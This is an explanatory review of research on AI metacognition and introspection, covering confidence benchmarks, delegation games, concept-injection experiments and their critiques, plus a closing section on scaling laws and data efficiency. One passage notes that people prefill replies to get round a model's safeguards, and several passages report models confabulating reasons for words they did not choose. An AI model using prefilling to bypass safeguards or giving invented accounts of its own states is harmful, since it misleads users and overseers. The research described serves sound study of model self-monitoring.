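One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, which checks how accurately a model assesses its confidence, whether it changes its behaviour when it is uncertain, and whether the two are connected. Its designers tested eight models on mathematics, logic and factual knowledge. *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), a press release from their employer, Eros Innovation, describes this method but gives no scores. *Prajna-Bench* (2026), an entry in the metacognition track, publishes scores. It gave seven models 100 items each, three times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 0.58, OpenAI's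 GPT-5.4 scored 0.53, and Google's much smaller Gemma-3-27B came last with 0.30. The entrant produced these figures on a scale of its own design, so they are better evidence of how the models rank than of how far any of them falls short of people.

### Delegating and second chances

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tests models' self-knowledge without asking them how confident they are. It borrows its approach from research on animals, which can show uncertainty by opting out of a difficult trial. Ackerman tested 17 models released between early 2024 and August 2025 on hard science questions and obscure factual ones.

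In his Delegate Game, a model first sees the results of a practice round, including which questions a simulated teammate got right. It then has to maximise the team's score by either answering each new question or delegating it to the teammate. If the model would get 50 of 100 questions right alone and the teammate would get 60, the model can score 60 by delegating everything. To do better, it has to keep the questions it is likely to get right and delegate the rest.

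A model might do this by noticing which questions look hard in general. Ackerman therefore used statistics to remove the influence of clues such as the question's topic, its length and, for the science questions, human ratings of its difficulty. He measured how closely each model's decisions still followed its earlier success on the same questions. On this scale, 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Many models scored above 0, but none above 0.3 on any set of questions.

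Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, because a model can be unsure and still answer correctly. Ackerman also compared the decisions with how evenly each model spread its probabilities over the possible answers, which is closer to what the model would have to detect. By this measure, the best model reached almost 0.5. Newer models generally did better, although the two newest, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were unimpressive.

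The models often relied at least as much on how hard a question looked, and they sometimes misjudged the difficulty. Several delegated more when the answer was a number, although they were better than average at those questions. Others hardly delegated at all, even to a teammate with a perfect record, which Ackerman thinks may be a result of later training. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better than the stronger member of the team would have done alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones.

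Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. He shows the model a question it has answered before, without the answer it gave, then tells it that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. If the model can predict what it would naturally answer, it can avoid giving that answer again. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so he compared the results with a version in which he told the model only that its first response was lost.

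Allowing for that, even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. He also checked whether the models were guessing at random, picking implausible answers or making their choices noisier. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini had results that he couldn't explain in any of these ways on either set of multiple-choice questions. The models ranked differently in the Delegate Game, which suggests that knowing whether one can answer and knowing what one would answer are separate skills.

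Ackerman's results are good evidence that some models had a weak ability to use information about their own likely errors. He can't rule out that developers had taught some models which kinds of questions they get wrong. No people played the games, so the 0.3 can't be compared with a human score. The models are also more than a year old, and he found that this ability was growing.

### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

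Another approach compares a model's knowledge of itself with another model's knowledge of it. Binder and co-authors (2024) trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first model's behaviour, using the same examples. The first model's predictions were more accurate. If both had learned only from the examples, they should have done about equally well, so the first model apparently had privileged access to information about itself.

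However, the first model may have produced the behaviour internally and then described the result. If someone asks you whether the name of the first bird you think of begins with a vowel, you can think of a bird and check its first letter without knowing why that bird came to mind. Singh and colleagues accept that a model doing this has privileged access, but they don't count it as introspection in their strict sense, and they note that Binder and co-authors had recognised this possibility. The model also needed special training. Chen and co-authors (2023) had tried a similar test and found that models could not predict what they would say.

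Song and co-authors (2025) tested whether models have privileged access to their own knowledge of language and found no evidence that they do. They compared the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences with its answer when asked directly which one is grammatical. If the model had privileged access, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model, but they did not. A model can thus be very good at grammar, and give sensible answers about it, without privileged access to its own knowledge.

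They have also proposed a general standard, that a model should count as introspecting only if its reports are more reliable than an outsider's could be with the same amount of computation or less. Gemini's correct inference that its temperature setting was low probably fails this standard, because anyone could have drawn the same conclusion from the same sober prose. Gemini also couldn't do this dependably. When Comșa and Shanahan set the temperature high, it replied in erratic prose that it didn't directly have such a setting.

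Plunkett and co-authors (2025) tested whether models could report preferences that training had given them. They trained models to make choices by weighing several features, with the weights set at random. For example, a model might learn to choose between flats by giving a lot of weight to ceiling height, some to noise and almost none to price. They then asked the models how much weight they gave each feature, and the reports were accurate. Since the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense or what people usually want in a flat.

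This is stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of mental arithmetic, because the experimenters knew the right answer and had ruled out the easiest way of guessing it. But the model may have recalled a fact about its preferences that it stored during training, rather than observed itself choosing. A woman may likewise know that she always picks the window seat without paying attention to how she picks it. An AI system could still use such stored knowledge to tell a user about a bias in advance, for instance, though it might not notice a new mistake as it happened.

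### Predicting labels from a model's own activations

Ji-An and co-authors (2025) tried to test more directly whether a model has access to its internal states. They gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, short statements about everyday conduct, such as telling a crying baby that one loves or hates her. They calculated a number from the model's activations for each statement and labelled the statement according to whether that number was high or low. In a fresh session, they showed the model some of the labelled statements and asked it to label new ones. It did much better than chance, which they took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

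But the labels might also be predictable from what the statements say. If statements about bad conduct tend to produce high numbers, the model can learn from the examples that bad conduct gets the "high" label, as it would learn any other pattern in a prompt. It could do this without access to its activations from the earlier session and without detecting anything about its present ones.

Singh and colleagues checked this in two ways. Some of the numbers came from a classifier trained to separate good conduct from bad using the model's activations. In one check, they shuffled the good and bad labels before training this classifier, so its output still depended on the activations but was no longer related to conduct. The model's accuracy then fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

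Other numbers came from the main directions in which the activations varied across statements. For these, Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the codes the network assigns to words before its layers process them. The classifiers had no access to the activations behind the labels, yet they did at least as well as the model.

Singh and colleagues found the same problem in a test by Steinmetz Yalon and co-authors (2026), which concerns conflicts between what a model learned in training and what its prompt claims. For example, a prompt might present evidence that Rome is the capital of France. The experimenters measure how strongly the model's activations favour each answer, sort the cases into three groups accordingly, and ask the model to predict the group. When the groups were based on support for the true answer, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers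 that saw only the codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 57%, though they had no information that the prompt contained a conflict. Singh and colleagues suspect that the grouping partly reflects how common the names are.

These controls show that a model could pass both tests without access to its internal states, not that it did. Models may also have done poorly with shuffled labels because a meaningless pattern is hard to learn from a limited number of examples, even for a system with some access to its activations. But the controls do remove the reason for treating success on these tests as evidence of introspection. Concept injection avoids this problem because it changes the activations without changing the prompt.

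### Whether self-monitoring improves the work

The practical version of the argument is that an AI system needs self-monitoring to catch and correct its own errors. Tests of this ability are easy to misread. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and then reviews all its answers without hints. It corrects 10 of the 40 wrong answers but changes 8 of the 60 right ones to wrong ones, so its score rises only to 62. If the experimenter had asked it to review only the wrong answers, the same 10 corrections would have raised its score to 70, but the experimenter would have identified the errors for it.

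A model can also spot an error and not correct it. zxsimon's prize-winning entry in another track of the Kaggle competition is a set of simple games that measure planning and the ability to change course. In one, a player can gather resources directly or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku spent five days on a farm that it could no longer finish in time. It wrote that this had been "a critical mistake", then concluded "I must finish what I started" and kept building.

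Too much checking can also do harm. In another of zxsimon's games, Alibaba's model Qwen3-30B found a winning match-up on its third turn. It then used more turns to confirm that the alternatives were worse, though it already had evidence that they were. It didn't commit to the match-up until about turn 13, when the rules had changed and the match-up no longer worked. Five people who tried the games found them easy. Good self-monitoring includes judging when another check is worthwhile, and prompting a model to check more often won't provide that judgment.

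Developers can instead make this judgment a separate part of the system. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) describes an agent that explicitly decides what work to do next, based on the results it already has. With three leading models on four benchmarks, it did better than agents without this step in every matched comparison at the main settings. It more often produced a correct answer somewhere in its work, and its judgments of that work were more reliable than the confidence of the component that had done it. It often kept improving with extra computation where the other agents levelled off.

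This is direct evidence that monitoring and control can improve an agent's work. The agent also used more of the computation it was allowed, which may explain part of the gain. The method doesn't require introspection in the strict sense, since the agent can judge results it has already produced. It is also ordinary engineering around existing models, so it counts against the view that such engineering can't provide practical self-monitoring.

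Training may build in the same habit. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, if a model corrects a mistake in its chain of thought and reaches the right answer, training reinforces the whole attempt, including the correction. But the reward depends on the final answer, so a wrong answer gets no reward even if the model labels it as probably wrong. Teaching a model to express uncertainty requires a different reward. Steyvers and Peters describe a method that rewards a model for conveying its uncertainty accurately to a listener. After this training, the model's stated confidence better distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones.

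zxsimon has noticed an improvement in everyday use, and gives part of the credit to extra computation at the time of use. Claude Opus, working in Anthropic's coding tool, now often makes a doubtful claim, remarks that it should look for evidence, and then investigates. That is one user's impression. It also isn't correction without outside feedback, because the coding tool lets the model look things up and run programs to test its claim.

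## Experiments that alter a model's internal state and ask whether it notices

To check a model's report about its internal state, an experimenter has to know what that state is. In concept injection, the experimenter knows the state because they created it. The method is based on activation steering, which researchers had already used to change how models behave.

### How concept injection works

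Lindsey first finds a pattern of activations for a concept such as bread. He asks the model "Tell me about bread" and records the activations at one layer just before the reply. He does the same for 100 other words, averages the results, and subtracts that average from the activations for bread. This largely cancels out whatever the requests have in common, such as their grammar, and leaves a list of numbers called the concept vector for bread.

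Real vectors contain thousands of numbers, but three are enough to show the calculation. If the activations for bread are (5, 2, 7) and the average is (4, 2, 3), the concept vector is (1, 0, 4). To inject it, the experimenter multiplies it by a chosen strength and adds the result to the model's activations at that layer while the model is doing something else:

new activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

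At strength 2, this adds (2, 0, 8), and the later layers compute with the altered numbers.

In the prompt, Lindsey tells the model that he can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so in half the trials. He then asks whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

Another model grades the replies. A reply counts as a hit only if it is coherent, claims to detect an injected thought and names the right concept. The claim must not come after the concept is named, because injecting the concept of bread makes a model more likely to write "bread", and the model could then infer from the out-of-place word that something was wrong. This rule excludes replies like one from Claude Opus 4.1, which denied detecting anything, mentioned amphitheatres in the next sentence, and then changed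 its answer. A false alarm is a claim to detect an injected thought when nothing was injected.

Morris and Plunkett (2025) argue that detecting an injection is better evidence than naming the injected concept, because the pattern for bread has no obvious link to the idea of having received an injection. They regard detection as the strongest existing test of whether a self-report depends on the state it describes.

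### Hits and false alarms in Claude models

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 scored hits in only about 20% of trials, even at the best layer and strength. Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination, so 20% is about 10 hits, and choosing the best combination afterwards tends to inflate the result. None of the released Claude models gave a false alarm in 100 trials, which suggests a true false-alarm rate below about 3%. The hits are therefore unlikely to be luck.

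Opus 4.1 detected injected concepts best when they were added about two-thirds of the way through the network. Injections in later layers sometimes made it mention the concept without detecting anything odd. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best. Weaker injections usually went undetected, while very strong ones made the concept dominate the reply. After a strong injection of "dust", the model reported a faint speck of dust, as if it could see one.

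Detection also depended on the kind of pattern injected. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", and detected random patterns in only 9 of 100 trials, even at a much higher strength. Subtracting a concept vector worked about as well as adding one, but the words the model then named had no discernible connection to the injection. Lindsey suspects the model was right to report something unusual but made up the content.

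Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in the study, but among the other models, capability didn't strongly predict success. Models that had only been pretrained gave many false alarms and did no better than chance overall. Opus 4.1, the newest model Lindsey tested, is now more than a year old.

### Thoughts, text and intentions

Injecting a concept might make a model behave as if the word for it were in the prompt. To test this, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept while the model read a sentence, then asked it either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. Every model did both tasks well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, so the models could keep the injected concept separate from the text to some extent. But their performance dropped substantially when Lindsey left out the instruction to answer immediately.

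Another experiment used prefilling, in which a user writes part of the model's reply for it. Lindsey gave the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, filled in "bread" as the answer, and then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread while the model read the sentence, it was more likely to claim the word as its own, and it invented a reason for having thought of it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting bread after the answer, didn't have this effect. The model seems to compare the answer with its own earlier activations instead of judging only whether the word fits the sentence.

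This ability could be useful outside the laboratory, because people prefill replies to get round a model's safeguards and developers train models to resist this. The effect was strongest slightly more than halfway through the network, at a different layer from the one where injected thoughts were easiest to detect. Lindsey concludes that models probably have several narrow mechanisms of this kind rather than a single faculty of introspection.

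He also asked models to think about a word, such as "aquariums", while writing an unrelated sentence. The pattern for aquariums was stronger in their activations than when he told them not to think about the word, and promising a reward for thinking about it worked as well as an instruction. In Opus 4.1 the pattern faded by the last layer, so it didn't influence the words the model wrote, but in older Claude models it persisted. This is a kind of control over internal states, but Lindsey notes that it may not need introspection, because the model may just mark certain topics in a prompt as deserving attention, as it would if a user asked it to write about them.

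### A general push toward "yes"

Models usually answer "no" when asked whether they detect an injected thought. If injections make them more likely to answer "yes" to any question, they will appear to detect injections even if they notice nothing. *Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found this effect in the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

A language model gives each possible next word a score before it turns the scores into probabilities. Without an injection, "no" scored 3.96 higher than "yes", which made it about 52 times as likely. A strong injection at the first layer raised the score of "yes" relative to "no" by 3.19 on average. After an adjustment for the model's initial preference for "no", this looked like 97% accuracy at detecting injections. But the same injection caused a shift of 3.22 towards "yes" on factual questions whose answer is plainly no, such as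 whether people can breathe underwater without equipment. The two shifts were almost identical across all 40 combinations of layer and strength. They also weren't large enough to overcome the initial preference, so on average the model would still have answered "no".

The same small model did much better at tasks in which a push toward "yes" couldn't help. Hahami and colleagues injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one. At the best setting, it was right 88% of the time, against 10% for guessing. When they injected two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The model could do both tasks only when the injection was in the first few layers. An injection so close to the input may act much like a change of wording, so the model may have been picking out the sentence that read oddly.

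Lindsey had already tested for this problem by injecting concepts while asking Opus 4.1 twenty unrelated questions whose answer was no, including whether it was human. He found no increase in "yes" answers, so the result for Llama-3.1-8B doesn't carry over directly to Claude. But he counted only final answers and didn't measure the model's underlying scores for "yes" and "no". A bias toward "yes" too weak to change the answer to an easy question might still change the answer to a strange one about injected thoughts.

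In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) put odder control questions to two much larger models, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as readily as in itself. These results show a substantial push toward answering "yes" to questions about injection and odd experiences. At some layers, however, Qwen reported injections in itself more often than it said "yes" to any of the control questions, so the push doesn't fully explain its reports.

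Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), including Lindsey, looked for the push inside Google's Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They split 500 concepts into those the model detected fairly often and those it mostly missed, then found the direction in which the two groups' concept vectors differed on average. If detection came only from a push in that direction, swapping the component along it between the groups should have made the model miss the concepts it had detected and detect those it had missed. Among concepts the model detected fairly often, the swap cut detection from 66% to 39%. Swapping everything except that component cut it almost as much, to 44%.

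Macar and colleagues also took pairs of concepts that the model readily detected and injected the difference between the two, first in one direction and then in the other. In 23% of pairs, the model reported an injection both times. If the injection only pushed the model toward "yes", reversing it would push the model toward "no". Together, these tests are good evidence that Gemma's detection involves more than a general tendency to agree.

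### Noticing without identifying

The results for Qwen and Llama also show that a model may detect an injected concept but often fail to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts and found no false alarms in their 80 control trials. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected injections in 4% to 54% of coherent replies, and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of coherent replies at any layer.

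Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. If the models had a vague sense of the injected concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as another instrument when the concept was "trumpets". Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. These seem to be the words a model falls back on when it has to name something.

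Lederman and Mahowald argue that models first detect an anomaly and then guess its content. On this account, they sometimes guess correctly because the injection makes the right word more likely, and not because they have identified what they detected. Three further experiments support this:

- In place of the model's "Ok" before the question, they put the name of the concept, such as "Bread". In Qwen, this raised correct naming by up to 18 percentage points and detection by up to 11. The out-of-place word caused no false alarms by itself.
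- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through the reply. Qwen detected injections about as often, but for injections in the later layers it mentioned the right concept much less.
- They measured how soon Qwen made its guess. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Right ones came later, after about 43 words at one of the layers, as if the continuing injection needed time to displace "apple".

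This criticism narrows Lindsey's finding but doesn't overturn it. He never claimed that detection and naming use the same mechanism, and he also thinks detection is the part that needs explaining. A hit now looks like a real detection followed by a name that ordinary steering could have supplied. Lederman and Mahowald still tentatively conclude that these models can introspect. They compare the models to people as Nisbett and Wilson described them, who can notice that something has happened in their minds but tend to make up an account of it. If that comparison is right, failing to identify the content doesn't clearly set models apart from people.

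### Injected patterns and obsessive prompts

In Lindsey's design, the only unusual trials are the ones with an injection, so a model could succeed by detecting that something was odd without detecting that its activations had been altered. Singh and colleagues separate these possibilities with a condition they call "gaslight". They inject nothing, but they repeatedly tell the model in the prompt that it is obsessed with a concept and must bring it up in every response. A model that detects alterations to its activations should not report an injection here.

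The table shows how often three models reported one when their only choices were "injection" and "no injection".

| Model | Nothing done | Pattern injected | Obsessive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 11% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 36% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 0% | 4% |

Gemma reported an injection far more often when given an obsessive prompt than after an actual injection. Qwen2.5 72B almost never reported an injection, so it didn't show Lindsey's effect. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B did show it, but they also often reported an injection when given the obsessive prompt without one.

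This mistake is understandable when there are only two answers to choose from, because "no injection" could seem to deny that anything strange was going on. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third answer, but the models still couldn't reliably tell the two interventions apart. In the main version of the test, Llama 3.1 70B did no better than chance. In another version, it labelled 40% of injections correctly and called 38% prompt manipulation, while it labelled 28% of the obsessive prompts correctly and called 17% injections. It answered "injection" more than twice as often for injections as for obsessive prompts, which suggests it was slightly sensitive to the difference, but not nearly enough to be reliable.

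The injection layer may also have made the task harder. Singh and colleagues used the settings at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant layer 2 of 80. As with the sentence experiments, an injection that early may act much like a change to the prompt, so a model might reasonably confuse the two. Opus 4.1 detected injections best much deeper in the network, where the two might be easier to tell apart.

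Singh and colleagues couldn't check this because nobody outside Anthropic has the necessary access to the Claude model Lindsey tested. Outsiders can send Claude an obsessive prompt, but they can't inject a concept, which requires changing numbers inside the network. Singh and colleagues' experiment shows that passing Lindsey's test isn't enough to establish that a model detects changes to its activations, but it doesn't show that Claude would fail the stricter test.

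They also concede that telling an injection from a strange prompt isn't the same as introspection. A person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing whether a song on the radio triggered it. Similarly, a model might represent its own state accurately but be wrong about the cause.

### Detecting a state and representing it

The second-order condition, that a report must rest on a representation of the system's own representations, is more demanding than either test. Singh and colleagues compare it to reflection, a feature of some programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective one can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Similarly, every language model uses its activations, but to meet the condition it must also represent them as its own internal states. For example, a model uses its activations to judge whether a film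 review is positive, but nobody would call that introspection.

Accurate reports can't establish whether a model is introspecting, as their example of a threshold rule shows. Suppose the overall size of a model's activations is normally between 90 and 110, injections raise it to about 130, and the rule reports an alteration whenever the size passes 120. The rule will detect nearly every injection, even though it responds only to size.

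Better evidence would come from varying size and alteration separately. An experimenter could inject a pattern that leaves the size at 100, then find an ordinary prompt that raises it to 130. A system that represented alterations should report one only after the injection, whereas the threshold rule would report one only after the prompt. Singh and colleagues also suggest checking whether the internal signal responds to many kinds of abnormality and whether the model uses it, for instance by hedging an answer or changing course. They don't claim that any of these tests would be decisive, because philosophers disagree about what makes one state a representation of another.

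The last two signs matter more to an AI system's practical abilities than the philosophical question does. A simple alarm would be useful if it made an agent recheck its work, whether or not the agent represented its state in the strict sense. But an alarm that responds to one quantity will miss faults that don't affect it, and a general system would encounter many of those.

### The circuit behind detection

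Evidence about how models detect injections could help show whether they use anything more than a simple alarm. Macar and colleagues traced the process in Gemma 3 27B by looking at features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of content. Some features in the later layers, which the researchers call gates, push the model to answer "no". Gates are most active when there is no injection and weaken as an injection gets stronger.

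In the layers just after the injection, a huge number of other features respond to departures from normal activity. Macar and colleagues call these evidence carriers. Some are topic-specific, such as features for geological terms that respond when the injected concept is granite, while others respond to many concepts. Each has only a slight effect, but together they suppress the gates. Once the gates are weak enough, the model no longer defaults to "no" and can report an injection. Claude handles names in a similar way. It refuses by default, and a familiar name suppresses the refusal.

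To test this account, Macar and colleagues changed the features directly. When they reset the leading gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from about 40% to 10%. When they copied the weakened gates into a run with no injection, the model reported one in up to 25% of trials. Resetting the evidence carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. Resetting the 200 features that most strongly favoured "yes" made no meaningful difference, which is further evidence against a general push toward "yes". Resetting the gates had much less effect on the model's ability to name the concept, which fits the finding that detection and naming are largely separate.

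This circuit is much more complex than a single threshold, because its evidence carriers together cover many kinds of departure from normal activity. It comes closer to what Singh and colleagues ask for, and they cite the work as a first step. But a circuit that adds up evidence of an anomaly and then allows the answer "yes" is still an anomaly detector, and it might not represent the anomaly as a fact about the model. Gemma 3 27B is also the model that misclassified almost half of the obsessive prompts as injections. Testing whether those prompts suppress the same gates would show whether the circuit responds specifically to altered activations or to anything strange.

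### How training affects detection

Ordinary models can detect injections, which is surprising because nobody trains them to. To find out where the ability comes from, Macar and colleagues tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B that its developer had published from successive stages of training. After pretraining, the model gave many false alarms, and learning to imitate example answers didn't help. It began to distinguish injections from control trials only after learning from pairs of better and worse answers.

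They then repeated that stage under different conditions. Training on pairs of answers produced a detection rate 14 percentage points above the false-alarm rate, while training the model only to imitate the better answer in each pair left it 14 points below. The subject of the training examples made little difference. The effect seems to have come from comparing answers, which is a standard part of how developers train chatbots.

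Other parts of training may hide the ability. Models learn to refuse some requests, and often to deny having thoughts. When Macar and colleagues removed the internal direction associated with refusal from Gemma, detection of fairly weak injections rose from 11% to 64%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7%. Lederman and Mahowald found a related effect in Qwen and Llama. Even when the models answered "no", the middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times as strongly as they did without an injection, and the last layers then suppressed the "yes".

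A little training can greatly improve detection. Macar and colleagues used 400 concepts to train a single vector, which they added to Gemma's activations at all times. On 100 new concepts, it raised detection by 75 percentage points and detection with correct naming by 55, without causing false alarms. Rivera and Africa (2026) adjusted a model's weights instead and reached 95.5% detection and 71.2% correct naming on new concepts, again with no false alarms, but the model became worse at refusing requests. Pearson-Vogel and co-authors (2026) raised detection in a Qwen model from 0.3% to 39.9% by including accurate information in the prompt about how introspection might work.

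These gains are evidence that ordinary engineering can supply this ability, at least in its narrow form. They are weaker evidence that models had been introspecting all along. Singh and colleagues point out that training for the task may give a special-purpose detector to a model that had no general ability before. Macar and colleagues think their vector mostly makes Gemma more likely to report what it already detects, because the vector helped even with injections in layers after the one where they added it, and the same parts of the network remained important.

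### Planted patterns and ordinary mistakes

Even a perfect detector of injected concepts might not help a model that is reasoning badly. An injected pattern for bread stands out in a conversation that has nothing to do with food, but most mistakes don't stand out this way. If a model uses a plausible but wrong formula in a physics problem, the formula comes from the model's own processing and suits the topic, so an anomaly detector may find nothing unusual. A correct but original idea might trigger the detector instead.

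Lindsey's prompt also tells the model what to look for. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the share of "yes" answers from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. An AI agent gets no warning that its next thought may be faulty, and would have to notice the problem while working on something else.

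The prefilling experiment is closer to ordinary self-monitoring, since the model checks what it appears to have said against what it was about to say. That check could catch output that departs from the plan, but not a bad plan that the output follows. The experiments also don't connect monitoring with control. A model can report an injected thought and can keep aquariums in mind when asked, but neither result shows it noticing a fault and changing its approach in response.

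A closer test would alter a step in a task the model is already doing. For example, while a model adds 36 and 59, an experimenter could change its internal result for the last digit from 5 to 6, without mentioning injections, and see whether the model corrects the sum before answering. The experimenter could then check whether the model's activations differ between sums it gets right and sums it gets wrong without interference, and whether the model uses any difference.

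## Calculations of how much more data models need than people

Patel gets his figure of 200 million tokens by assuming that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 13 minutes of continuous talk in every waking hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, that is 210 million words. The number of tokens would be somewhat higher, because some words take more than one, but this barely changes the comparison. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens is trained on about 100,000 times as much language as a person receives, and for one trained on 200 trillion the ratio is a million. Patel calls the gap close to a million-fold, which is accurate only for the upper part of his range.

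The figure for people may be too high. Recordings of children under four suggest that they hear a few million words a year from adults. At that rate, they would hear fewer than 100 million by adulthood, and the gap between models and people would be a few times wider.

A more serious difficulty is that models and people end up with different skills. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry, which no 18-year-old can do. Language models have also been better than people at predicting the next word for several years. Some of the extra data went into this breadth and precision. Measuring sample efficiency would require finding how little text a model needs to match a person at the things that person can do, which a count of total training data doesn't show.

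### Counting what people see and hear

Language is only a small part of what a child takes in. Patel estimates that everything a person senses by adulthood amounts to tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. If the total were 100 billion, or about 260 tokens per waking second, a model trained on 40 trillion tokens would have used 400 times as much data as a person, compared with 200,000 times if only language is counted.

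Measured in raw sensory signals, a child receives more data than a language model. Recordings from guinea-pig retinas suggest that each fibre of the human optic nerve carries about 10 bits a second. Each eye has about a million fibres, and the second eye adds perhaps 20% to the information from the first. Vision therefore supplies about 12 million bits a second, or 2.4 quadrillion bits over the 200 million or so seconds that a child is awake before turning 12. If a token of text carries about 4 bits of information, 40 trillion tokens contain 160 trillion bits.

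| What counts as the person's data | Person | Model | Who has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by adulthood | 200 million tokens | 40 trillion tokens | The model, by 200,000 times |
| All sensory input by adulthood, at 260 tokens a second | 100 billion tokens | 40 trillion tokens | The model, by 400 times |
| Raw signals from the eyes by age 12 | 2.4 quadrillion bits | 160 trillion bits | The person, by 15 times |

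The two sensory estimates differ mainly in how they treat repetition. A child who looks at a wall for a minute receives hundreds of millions of bits from her eyes and learns almost nothing new. Nobody knows how much of what people see is similarly redundant, so researchers have no agreed way to convert visual input into tokens.

Patel replies that the amount of sensory input can't matter much, because blind or deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. He adds that deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He cites no studies for either claim, and the second depends on how one counts signed conversation, which is also language.

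How well blind people learn is still good evidence that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain human efficiency, since vision supplies most of the bits. If people learned efficiently because of hundreds of terabytes of visual data, those who never received it should learn much more slowly. It is weaker evidence that sensory experience doesn't matter at all, because a blind child still handles objects, moves around and hears what happens when she drops something. A modest amount of this experience might teach most of what there is to learn about space and objects, and a model trained only on text gets none of it.

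### How much data a larger model could save

The brain is also bigger than today's models, at least by a simple count. Patel puts the brain at 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, and leading models at roughly 5 trillion weights. Larger models generally learn more from each token, so he uses a scaling law to work out whether further growth could bring them to human sample efficiency.

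Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They fitted a formula to the results, which researchers call the Chinchilla scaling law after a model the team built to test its findings:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss, the average penalty the model receives for its predictions at the end of pretraining.
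- N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. The fitted value is 1.69.
- A and α set how much loss comes from the model's limited size and how quickly growth reduces it. The fitted values are 406.4 and 0.34.
- B and β do the same for limited data. The fitted values are 410.7 and 0.28.

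The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D, so on a fixed budget, a model that is 1% larger gets about 1% less data. The extra size lowers the size term, A/N^α, by about α per cent, and the lost data raises the data term, B/D^β, by about β per cent. At the best split, which researchers call compute-optimal, these two changes cancel out:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the same condition with calculus. Under this condition, the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two add up to (1 + β/α) times the data term.

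Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The size term falls to zero, and the data term can grow to (1 + β/α) times its old value before the loss returns to where it started. Since the data term shrinks in proportion to D^β, the infinite model can reach the old loss with less data by a factor of

(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this is about 8.5. However, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the original results from a published graph and fitted the formula again. They found that the original fit was poor, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected exponents, 0.3478 and 0.3658, give about 7.1. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits the formula to results from a different collection of web text, with α and β both about 0.353, which also gives 7.1. Patel's round figure of 10 is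 about right for a model that starts from the compute-optimal split.

*Agentic Large Language Models* explains that training on about 20 tokens per weight gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but developers deliberately train many small models on far more data because small models are cheaper to run. For example, a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the same as Llama-3.1-8B, has had 1,875 tokens per weight.

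With the original constants, this model has a size term of 0.175 and a data term of 0.084, which add up to 0.259. An infinitely large model has no size term, so its data term could rise to 0.259, about 3.1 times as high, with the same total. It would need about 55 times less data. With the corrected constants, the size term is 0.173 and the data term is only 0.032, so an infinitely large model would need about 166 times less data.

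| Constants from | Saving from the compute-optimal split | Saving from 8 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 8.5 times | 55 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1 times | 166 times |

The small model has more to gain because most of its avoidable loss comes from its size. Patel says different constants wouldn't change the nature of his result, but a different starting point changes it substantially.

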